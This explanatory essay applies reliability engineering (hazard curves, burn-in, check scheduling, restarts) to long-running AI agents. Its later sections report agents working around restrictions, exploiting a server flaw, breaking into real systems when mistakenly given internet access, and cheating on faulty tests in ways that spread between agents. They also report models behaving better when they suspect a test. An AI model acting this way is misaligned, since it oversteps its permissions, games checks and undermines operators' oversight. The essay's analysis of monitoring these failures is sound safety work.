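A handover is harmful only in the case in the first row, and only if the agent itself has become more reliable. METR's repeated runs show no sign that the hazard falls within tasks and some evidence that it rises. If it does rise because of the agent's accumulated history, switching to a fresh agent would help.

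The table does not include the effects of the handover itself. A fresh agent has to find out what its predecessor knew, and it may receive a garbled account of the job, as some agents did in the teams described earlier. That is a good reason to avoid needless handovers, whatever the value of κ.

Splitting a task also lets somebody check the work after each part, which can outweigh the supposed disadvantage even if we accept the argument's numbers. Suppose a reliable test shows whether each 40-hour part is correct, and a fresh agent tries again whenever one fails. At 50% per attempt, the four parts take eight attempts on average, or 320 hours of human time. A single agent with a 20% chance needs about five attempts at the whole task, or nearly 800 hours, if failures show only at the end. The advantage shrinks if every agent fails on the same part, because retrying then achieves nothing.

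### What happens when an agent is replaced

In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested something close to a handover. They trained a small language model to check a coding agent's recent steps and flag runs that looked likely to fail. When a run was flagged, a fresh copy of the agent restarted the task. It couldn't see the earlier conversation, but it could look at the first copy's code changes and use or ignore them.

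With the alarm set to stop about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded, the results for Qwen3.6-27B were:

| What happens after an alarm | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| The original run continues | 66.6% |
| A fresh agent starts from nothing | 66.8% |
| A fresh agent can use the old code changes | 71.8% |

Replacing the agent did no harm here, and giving the new agent the old one's code without its conversation worked better than letting the old agent continue. Wang and colleagues passed on only the code because they had found that written summaries of the stopped run tended to lock the new agent into the old one's faulty reasoning.

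The alarm flagged runs that seemed to be in trouble, so the experiment gives little evidence about replacing an agent whose work is going well. The fresh agent also got a new budget, so the result does not show that a fresh agent is better in general. With a stricter alarm, meant to stop only 10% of successful runs, restarting with the old code solved 3 to 4 percentage points more tasks across three models but used 20.5–36.9% more tokens overall.

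Srinivasan and colleagues found that restarts look much worse when they have to share the original run's token budget. They replayed recorded runs, stopping some after 20,000 tokens and replacing each with another recorded run of the same task. When the two runs shared a limit of 75,000 tokens, the replacement had only 55,000 left and had to explore the software again. With Qwen3.5 and SWE-agent, letting every run continue solved 28.7% of tasks. Restarting the half of the runs that a prediction model rated least promising solved 20.7% and used slightly more tokens.

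One study compared continuing with restarting across 224 combinations of budget, stopping rule, and agent. In 223 of them, continuing solved at least as many tasks without using more tokens, and in 216 it solved more tasks, used fewer tokens, or both. In the remaining combination, restarting raised the success rate by 0.003 percentage points. Replacements that started from nothing had no advantage in either study, so the gain that Wang and colleagues measured seems to come from the work carried over to the replacement.

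### Can an operator spot a bad run early?

If most decisive errors happen early, stopping the affected runs should save a lot of money. This would be burn-in applied to runs. Researchers usually judge the monitors that flag these runs by their AUC, the probability that a monitor gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen failed run than to a randomly chosen successful one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect monitor.

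A high AUC can be misleading for the same reason as a good trial record. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two tasks that an agent attempts 10 times each. The agent solves the first task nine times and the second once. A monitor that ignores the runs and rates the second task as riskier has an AUC of 0.9 over all 20 runs. Among runs of the same task, its AUC is 0.5 because it gives them all the same rating.

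Published monitors often have reported AUCs of 0.85 to 0.94 across mixed tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared only runs of the same task by the same model and found early AUCs of 0.50 to 0.55. In their replays with fixed token budgets, stopping runs early became worthwhile only at an AUC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

Srinivasan and colleagues reached the same result with several kinds of monitor, though one of their four sets of runs also appears in the other study. After 20,000 tokens, 88% of the agents in their largest set had already run a test and 33% had edited code, yet the AUC for runs of the same task was still 0.50. It then rose slowly:

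| Tokens used | AUC for runs of the same task | Runs still going |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | about 0.50 | nearly all |
| 30,000 | 0.52 | 93% |
| 40,000 | 0.54 | 69% |
| 60,000 | 0.56 | 23% |

The burn-in trade-off is unfavourable here. A longer test reveals more, but most runs have finished by the time it reveals anything useful.

The result is consistent with the finding that decisive errors come early, because visible signs of failure usually appear several steps later. A mistaken assumption can look reasonable until something depends on it. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested only simple or small monitors, with at most 0.6 billion parameters, on agents that all used models with public weights. A stronger monitor might detect more, but Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues got weak early results even from monitors that read a model's internal activity.

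Monitors that mostly detect hard tasks can still save money. Srinivasan and colleagues found that agents solved up to 1.98 percentage points more tasks when a prediction model chose which runs to stop than when the same share of runs was stopped at random. About 1.75 points of this came from concentrating the stops on hard tasks, where runs rarely succeeded anyway. But an operator can avoid hard tasks without paying for the first 20,000 tokens of each one. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a predictor that reached an AUC of 0.84 on a standard set of software tasks before any run had begun.

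### Measured savings from stopping early

Several groups have nonetheless reported savings. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on completed runs and used them to check new runs at the fifth step and every third step after that. In *BAGEN* (2026), the agent's own model estimates at each turn whether it can still finish the task, and the run stops if the model judges that it can't. The table also includes the monitor from Wang and colleagues at its stricter setting, without restarts.

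| Monitor and setting | Saving | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna on easier tasks | 4.5% of the cost per solved task | 1% of successful runs |
| Liang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna on costlier tasks | 24% of the cost per solved task | 28% of successful runs |
| Liang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on costlier tasks | 31% of the cost per solved task | 8% of successful runs |
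| Wang and colleagues, four models | 14.6–20.4% of all tokens | about 5% of successful runs (target) |
| *BAGEN*, several models | 28–64% of tokens on failed runs | 1.6–4.2 percentage points of success |

The rows use different measures of savings, so they can't be ranked. In the second row, GPT-5.6 Luna would have solved 144 of 213 tasks without the monitor, which stopped about 40 of those successful runs. The cost per solved task still fell, because total spending fell by a larger percentage than the number of solved tasks. This tradeoff is worthwhile only if each solution is worth little more than it costs to produce.

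Liang and colleagues ran each agent only once per task, so their results cannot show whether the monitor was detecting bad runs or hard tasks. The main version of the monitor stopped none of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs on the easier tasks, so it saved nothing there. Large models predicted failure better in that setting but were too expensive to use. Claude Opus 5 reached an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.56 for the small monitor, but using it raised the cost per solved task by 35%.

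Much of the saving may also come from stopping long runs rather than from recognising early failures. Wang and colleagues saved 20.4% of tokens with Qwen3.6-27B, but a rule based only on the number of steps saved 11.4% at the same target for lost successes. Their monitor also raises no alarm in the first 20 steps, whereas the median decisive error in the earlier study of command-line tasks came at step 7, so the monitor works more like a cutoff for unproductive runs than like burn-in.

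Other systems stop early because the work may already be good enough. *EET* (2026) uses records of earlier runs to decide when an agent can stop producing and comparing further fixes. It stopped early on 8.6–14.0% of tasks, and success rates hardly changed in three of the six set-ups.

### Staged release and trial periods

In a staged release, a developer gives a new version to a small share of users and widens access if nothing goes wrong. In a trial period, an operator starts an agent on work where mistakes do little harm and gives it more important jobs later. Both resemble burn-in, except that they test a version or a configuration rather than an individual copy.

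Early trials of an agent are more useful than a burn-in of separate copies would be, because a fault that one copy reveals is present in all of them. A small trial can therefore protect every later user. But a fault that the trial misses will reach everyone at once, a risk that a manufacturer who burns in every chip does not face.

A staged release can work even if the hazard is constant. Before the trial, the developer does not know whether the new version has a high or a low failure rate. Each success makes a low rate more likely, so the developer has more reason to trust the version even though it has not improved.

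The number of trial tasks matters more than the number of copies, and running a few tasks many times would not replace a larger set of tasks. If a fault affects 1% of tasks, a trial needs about 300 independent tasks for a 95% chance of encountering it at least once. An operator would need about 190 tasks per configuration for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between SWE-agent and OpenHands in the earlier comparison, at the usual 5% significance level. Their success rates were 47% and 33%.

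The trial tasks should also resemble the later ones. Trial periods usually begin with easy or low-stakes jobs, but an agent may complete these only because they are easy. An operator can reduce the danger while keeping the tasks realistic, for example by running the trial in a copy of the real system or by having a person approve the agent's changes before they take effect. A copy will not reveal faults that exist only in the real system, so a short check there is still necessary.

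A trial tests only the configuration that went through it. Operators often change an agent's instructions, add tools or switch to a newer model, whereas chips do not change after they leave the factory. Each change can introduce a fault that was not there to be found in the earlier trial. After a substantial change, the agent is in effect a new unit and needs at least a partial new trial, even if the old version had worked for a long time without trouble.

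## What does each failure pattern imply for monitoring long deployments?

A trial is usually much shorter than the deployment that follows it, so an operator has to decide how far to trust a clean record. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 independent one-hour runs without failing. If its chance of failing in an hour were p, the chance of this record would be (1 − p)^1000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, which is therefore the 95% upper bound on the hourly failure probability. For any large number n of clean runs, the bound is about 3/n.

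### What a clean test guarantees

Suppose the operator wants the agent to work on one job for 100 hours. The test gives an upper bound of about 0.003 on the cumulative hazard over the first hour. Under a Weibull curve, the cumulative hazard grows in proportion to t^k, so over 100 hours it is at most about 0.003 × 100^k. The table compares this test with ten clean runs of 100 hours each, which also take 1,000 hours in total.

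| Shape k | Largest cumulative hazard over 100 hours, after the one-hour runs | Guaranteed chance of surviving 100 hours, after 1,000 one-hour runs | The same, after ten 100-hour runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 95% | 74% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 74% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 5% | 74% |
| 2 | 30 | practically nothing | 74% |

These are the lowest chances of success compatible with each test at 95% confidence, not forecasts, and the agent may be far better. The results from the one-hour runs also depend on the prefix assumption, that the first hour of a long job resembles a one-hour job. The results from the 100-hour runs depend on neither that assumption nor a value for k, because those runs test the hundredth hour directly. METR's repeated runs gave some evidence that k is above 1, so an operator who relies only on short tests takes a considerable risk. Showing at the same confidence that the agent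 has at least a 95% chance of success over 100 hours, without assuming a hazard shape, would take 59 clean full-length runs, or 5,900 hours.

The shape matters much less if the 100 hours are 100 unrelated one-hour jobs and the agent starts each one afresh. Every job then begins at age zero, so the guarantee is 74% for any value of k.

The runs also have to be independent. If the 1,000 runs were really 100 tasks attempted ten times each, and the task alone decided the outcome, they would count as only 100 runs. The bound on the hourly failure probability would rise to 3%, and the 100-hour guarantee at k = 1 would fall from 74% to 5%. Real agents fall between these extremes, because repeated runs of a task often, but not always, have the same outcome. METR warns that a test without enough variety may never include the type of task that would make the AI fail in actual use.

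### The limits of testing for rare failures

Software engineers met this problem long before there were AI agents. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how testing could ever support the targets for critical computers, such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours in civil aircraft. They assumed a constant failure rate about which the tester initially knows nothing. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, its chance of lasting another t hours is then

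t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 100 without one is 91%, and the chance of another 1,000 is 50%. The 91% is higher than the table's 74% because it averages over the possible failure rates instead of assuming the highest plausible one. The formula is the same as METR's success curve with β = 1 and a 50% horizon of t₀. The earlier frailty example produced that curve by averaging over tasks with different constant hazards, while here the tester averages over the possible values of one unknown hazard.

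By this formula, a program must run for a billion hours without failing before it has an even chance of lasting a billion more. Strong prior beliefs could shorten the test, but the conclusion would then depend almost entirely on those beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a tester who wants to show a median life of a million hours after testing for only 1,000 must essentially believe in that median life before the test starts.

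A good record with earlier products provides only limited assurance about the next one. If a development method has met its target n times out of n, and the tester began with no opinion of it, the chance that it will do so again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successful versions of an agent, the sixth would have a 6/7 chance, or 86%, of meeting its target, assuming it resembles the earlier ones.

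Repairing faults as they appear also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. After 40 failures, one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined had been tested for 22 times as long as the estimated average time to its next failure. After 130 failures, it had been tested for 70 times as long. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and there is no upper limit on the harm it could do.

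In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to see a highly reliable system fail in testing. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, testing one copy would take over a million years on average to produce a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce that to 114 years.

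Most operators of AI agents need far less reliability than that, and agents are easy to copy. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails at most once per 100,000 hours on average, a tester needs about 300,000 hours without a failure, which 10,000 copies could complete in 30 hours each. But this method assumes a constant hazard, because 30-hour runs provide no data on failures in the hundredth hour, however many copies are tested.

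Butler and Finelli point out that a changing failure rate would require still more testing. The tester would have to put the system into a random state typical of a given point in the mission, feed it random inputs, and repeat this for every point of interest. This is awkward for a flight computer but fairly practical for an agent, because a tester could save the conversations and files from long runs at hour 99 and continue many copies from there. A thousand continuations without a failure would bound the failure probability in the hundredth hour at about 0.3%, without repeating the first 99 hours each time. The saved runs would have to be varied, and the tester would have to know that none had already gone wrong.

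Tests can also skip idle time. Butler and Finelli calculate how much testing a system needs to show that it meets a reliability target, if each test takes a tenth of a second. A system that receives ten inputs per second needs 1.14 million years of testing, while one that receives one input per day needs only 1.3 years. An agent that waits for an occasional email is closer to the slower system. Butler and Finelli warn, however, that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that the tester must also decide whether every answer is right. For an agent's work, judging the answer may take much longer than producing it.

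### How to spread checks over a deployment

Since no affordable test rules out later failures, the operator also has to check the agent while it works. Suppose that each check costs c and reveals whether the run has already failed, and that an undetected failure costs L per hour. If the checks are τ hours apart, a failure goes undetected for τ/2 hours on average. While the agent is working, the expected cost per hour is

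c/τ + L × h(t) × τ/2

A longer interval reduces the cost of checking and raises the cost of delay. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

checks per hour = 1/τ = √(L × h(t) / 2c)

At a hazard of 1% per hour, with checks that cost $5 and undetected failures that cost $20 an hour, the best interval is about seven hours. Quadrupling the hazard only doubles the number of checks. The best schedule is therefore less lopsided than the hazard itself, as the timing of ten checks over a 100-hour job illustrates:

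| Shape k | First check | Fifth check | Ninth check | Share of cumulative hazard in the first 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (hazard falls) | 6 hours | 42 hours | 88 hours | 25% |
| 1 (constant) | 10 hours | 50 hours | 90 hours | 10% |
| 2 (rises) | 22 hours | 63 hours | 93 hours | 1% |

Checks should be concentrated near the start if the hazard is falling, evenly spaced if it is constant, and increasingly frequent if it is rising. But even spacing works nearly as well for moderately falling or rising hazards, provided failures are rare enough that most runs finish. The best evenly spaced schedule is then only 3% worse than the ideal one at k = 0.6 and 6% worse at k = 2. At k = 3.3, the steepest estimate for GPT-5, it is 18% worse.

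The shape has a much larger effect on how many checks the job needs, because it determines how much risk is still possible after a clean short test. In the first table, the same 1,000 clean one-hour runs were consistent with a cumulative hazard of up to 0.05 at k = 0.6 and up to 30 at k = 2. When k is unknown, even spacing is a sensible default, but it is not sensible to assume that the total risk is small.

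If the hazard falls during a run, the operator can reasonably check less often once the run has passed several checks, whatever the cause of the fall. This holds even if the hazard falls only because some tasks are easy and others are hard. The next task may be hard, though, so checks should be timed from the start of each task. An agent that works through a queue of jobs for a month should get extra checks at the start of each job, not just in its first week.

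A check can also come too early to catch an error. In the failed command-line runs described earlier, the median decisive error came at step 7, but the first visible sign came only at about step 16. An operator who closely checked only the first ten steps would approve many runs that had already gone wrong. Even if the hazard falls steeply, some checks should come late enough for mistakes to be visible.

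None of this helps if an action does its damage at once, such as deleting a customer's only copy of a file. Somebody has to approve an action like that before the agent takes it. If reviewers have time for only some of the actions, they should pick the riskiest. If they judged risk only by how long the agent had been working, they would do all their reviews at the start when the hazard falls over time and at the end when it rises. In practice, the action itself is probably a much better guide to risk than the time elapsed.

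Better agents may not need proportionally less supervision. METR expects that an AI that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, which take people longer to deal with. In the formula above, the time spent on checks is proportional to √(h × c). If the hazard halves but each check takes twice as long, the operator spends as much time on checks as before.

Using a second model as the monitor saves labour, but its mistakes may coincide with the agent's. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem in systems that run several independently written versions of a program, which tend to fail together because some inputs are difficult for all of them. Suppose that on the easy half of an agent's cases, the agent makes a mistake 1% of the time and the monitor misses 1% of mistakes. On the hard half, both rates are 19%. Undetected mistakes then occur in 1.8% of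 all cases, compared with the 1% estimated by multiplying the two average rates of 10%.

### When planned replacement pays

Instead of waiting for a failure, an operator could replace the agent with a fresh copy after T hours. Let R be the cost of a planned replacement and F the larger cost of a failure, including the replacement that follows it. The average cost per hour is

[R × S(T) + F × (1 − S(T))] / (average hours until replacement or failure)

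With a constant hazard λ, the average time in the denominator is (1 − S(T))/λ, and the formula becomes

λF + λR × S(T) / (1 − S(T))

The λF term is the cost of failures and does not depend on T. The other term is the cost of planned replacements, which is always positive and shrinks towards zero as T grows. The cheapest policy is therefore never to replace a working agent. With a falling hazard, replacement is even worse, because it swaps a low-risk agent for a high-risk one.

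For example, take agents with a median life of 100 hours, a planned replacement that costs $10 and a failure that costs $100:

| Shape k | Cost per 100 hours if agents run until they fail | Cost per 100 hours with replacement every 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $36 | $127 |
| 1 | $69 | $91 |
| 2 | $94 | $50 |

Replacing the agent every 40 hours nearly halves the cost at k = 2, where it is close to the best possible schedule, but more than triples it at k = 0.6.

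Planned replacement is worthwhile only if the hazard rises over time and, as with handovers, the fresh copy is free of whatever was raising it. The overall hazard curve is enough for timing checks, but to decide on replacement an operator also needs to know whether the cause of the rise would carry over to the fresh copy.

The calculation also assumes that the operator notices every failure immediately. When failures go unnoticed, replacing the agent can end an undetected failure, which may make replacement worthwhile even if the hazard is constant. Replacement helps in this way only if the new agent does not continue from the faulty work.

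### Why engineers restart working software

Computer programs are a closer precedent than pumps. Butler and Finelli note that software does not wear out as hardware does, and that its faults are there from the beginning. But the internal state of a program that runs for weeks can still deteriorate, which engineers call software aging. The program may fail to release files, corrupt some of its data, or accumulate rounding errors. Garg, Telek and colleagues (1995), in *Analysis of software rejuvenation using Markov regenerative stochastic petri net*, attribute software aging in servers to repeated and possibly faulty use by many clients.

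The usual remedy is to shut the program down in an orderly way and immediately restart it in a clean internal state. In *Software rejuvenation*, Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995) recommended doing this to a server periodically, at its quietest time, to increase its overall availability. Dohi later treated the timing as a cost problem like the one above. In *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation*, he extended the model of Huang and colleagues and derived the restart schedule with the lowest expected cost per unit of time.

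An agent resembles such a program in some ways. Its model's weights stay the same throughout a deployment, as a program's code does, while its conversation, notes and working files keep changing. The self-conditioning experiments described earlier give one reason to think that these sometimes raise the agent's failure rate, in which case clearing them should help.

The analogy is weakest when it comes to what a restart loses. A restarted server needs little of what was in its memory, but an agent's conversation may be the only record of what it has tried and why. For long computations, engineers handle this by saving the program's state at intervals, which they call checkpointing. In *Minimizing Completion Time of a Program by Checkpointing and Rejuvenation*, Garg, Huang and colleagues combine checkpoints, which help a program recover after a failure, with planned restarts, which aim to prevent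 one, so that long programs finish sooner.

Checkpoints are less dependable when mistakes stay hidden. Suppose an operator saves an agent's state every five steps, the agent makes its decisive error at step 7, and the first sign of trouble appears at step 16. The checkpoints from steps 10 and 15 already contain the error, so only the one from step 5 is clean. The operator should therefore keep several old checkpoints and not assume the newest is safe.

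### Does clearing an agent's context help?

An operator can reset an agent's context by starting a new conversation, usually with some notes from the old one. Compaction instead replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary so the agent can keep working within its context window.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides evidence on resets from an experiment about cheating. Agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code could not pass it. They could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test, which their instructions forbade. Some agents also saw a record in which a teammate's cheat had been accepted. They then moved on to a new problem with an empty record.

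| How the agent reached the second problem | Cheated, after an accepted cheat on the first problem | Cheated, after an empty record on the first problem |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | 70% | 32% |
| Fresh agent with the first agent's written notes | 39% | 32% |

The reset removed most of the effect. With 84 or 168 agents in each group, the remaining seven-point difference could easily be chance. An agent's own history can have a similar influence. When Vaid presented the cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents cheated.

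But the reset only returned agents to their starting rate, which was still about a third. It also concerned one kind of bad influence that carried over from one problem to the next, rather than a failure rate that grows over days of work.

Resets may help less when the notes contain the problem, as with the written summaries of stopped runs that Wang, Lyu and colleagues decided against using. Compaction could have the same weakness, because the summary is based on the conversation that contains the problem. An agent that believes a broken program works will probably write that belief into the summary and leave out the error messages that might have corrected it. An operator could test this by saving one long run, continuing it with the full conversation, a summary, or only the files, and comparing how often each version fails.

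### Does harmful behaviour depend on elapsed time?

So far, failure has meant not completing a task. An agent can also complete its task while doing something its operator would never have allowed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models doing this on real websites and systems. In some cases Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and in others it submitted a sensitive form it should have left alone. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal.

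These cases cannot be placed on a hazard curve. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company did not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected. The descriptions do suggest that elapsed time is the wrong clock. An agent can work around a restriction only when it meets one, which might happen in the first minute or the fiftieth hour. A simple model is

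harmful actions per hour = (risky situations per hour) × (chance of a harmful action in each)

If risky situations arise at a steady rate and the agent's response to them does not change, the hazard is constant. Even with no change in the agent, the hazard can look like infant mortality if the agent runs into most restrictions while setting up its work, or like wear-out if the operator gradually gives it more access.

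Under this model, the strength of the evidence from a clean test depends on how many times the agent met a restriction, not on how many hours it ran. Suppose an agent meets a restriction 20 times in 1,000 test hours and respects it every time. The 95% upper bound on its chance of working around the next restriction is 14%. In a job where it meets a restriction every hour, the bound on harmful actions is also 14% per hour, nearly 50 times the 0.3% that the test hours alone would suggest. A test with no restrictions provides no direct evidence about how the agent treats them. Models also often suspect that they are being tested, which makes their good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of how they will behave in real work.

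Monitoring should also respond to the situations an agent is in. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that reacts when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. None of these triggers depends on how long the model has been running. Checks at fixed times are still useful for catching harmful behaviour that nobody thought to build a trigger for.

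### One cause, many copies

Hazard models usually assume that units fail independently, but copies of an agent in the same situation may all do the same thing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

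Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other incidents, all from tests built by the same outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake connected them to the internet. This one mistake led several models to break into real systems. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company's website in four separate runs.

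Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases of similar severity, which puts the rate at one incident per 120 million transcripts, compared with about one run in five in the UK test. The rates are not directly comparable, because most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access and the UK runs were a separate set. Still, an average over every kind of work is a poor guide to what happens when many copies enter the same risky situation.

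An operator running 1,000 copies of an agent, each with an average 0.1% chance of a harmful action per day, can expect about one harmful action a day if the copies act independently. But the same average could come from a situation that arises on one day in 200 and causes a fifth of the copies to act harmfully. About 200 copies would then misbehave on that day, while the other 199 days would pass without incident.

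Independent failures and failures with a shared cause need different monitoring. An operator who reviews 15 randomly chosen copies a day has only a 1.5% daily chance of catching a harmful action if the copies fail independently. When failures share a cause, the same review has a 96% chance of catching at least one on the day they happen. A small sample is therefore good at detecting shared causes, but this helps only if the operator reviews it quickly and can stop all the copies at once, since stopping only the copy that was caught would leave nearly all the others running.

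Long periods without incidents are also less reassuring when the same situation would cause every copy to fail. After 100 days without an incident, 1,000 copies have accumulated 100,000 days of work, but the operator has only 100 days of evidence about how often that situation arises. If it arises on one day in 200, there is a 61% chance that it would not arise in the first 100 days.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

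The risk to one agent can also depend on what other agents do. In another of Vaid's experiments, 12 networks of 256 agents worked on programming problems over five rounds. Each agent could see the previous code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network, along with 64 agents that always submitted honest code.

On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Other differences between rounds or parts of a network could explain part of that gap, but experiments in which Vaid controlled what agents saw support a causal effect. With no cheat in the record, 9% of GPT-4.1 agents and 17% of GPT-5.6 Terra agents cheated. With one accepted cheat in the record, the shares were 86% and 58%.

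Contagion can look like wear-out. Suppose the cheating rates of 44% for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% for other agents apply in every round, and the cheaters are scattered at random. When 1% of agents cheat, about 6% have a cheating neighbour, and the average agent has a 4.5% chance of cheating in the next round. That chance rises to 22% when 10% of agents cheat and 39% when 30% do. Every agent's hazard rises over time as cheating spreads, although no agent has become worse at resisting a bad example.

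Replacing the agents one by one would do little about this, because each new agent would join the same neighbours and read the same record. The reset that worked in Vaid's earlier experiment gave the new agent an empty record as well as a new conversation. An operator who restarts an agent but leaves the cheats in the team's shared files removes only the influence of the old conversation.

An AI reviewer that checked the submissions rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it went on to cheat. This suggests that operators should also remove rejected cheats from the record.

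The danger varies greatly with the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. On the networks' second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and most experiments began with a planted cheat, so the results cannot show how often an outbreak would start in ordinary work.

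In the networks, warnings from honest agents slowed the spread of cheating, which reached 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when the honest agents kept quiet. In smaller teams, the effect of a warning depended on how the record showed the first cheat. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not label the cheat, but 82% did if it showed the cheat as accepted. The most useful time to monitor a team of agents may therefore be just before an automated check accepts the first cheat, however long the agents have been running.
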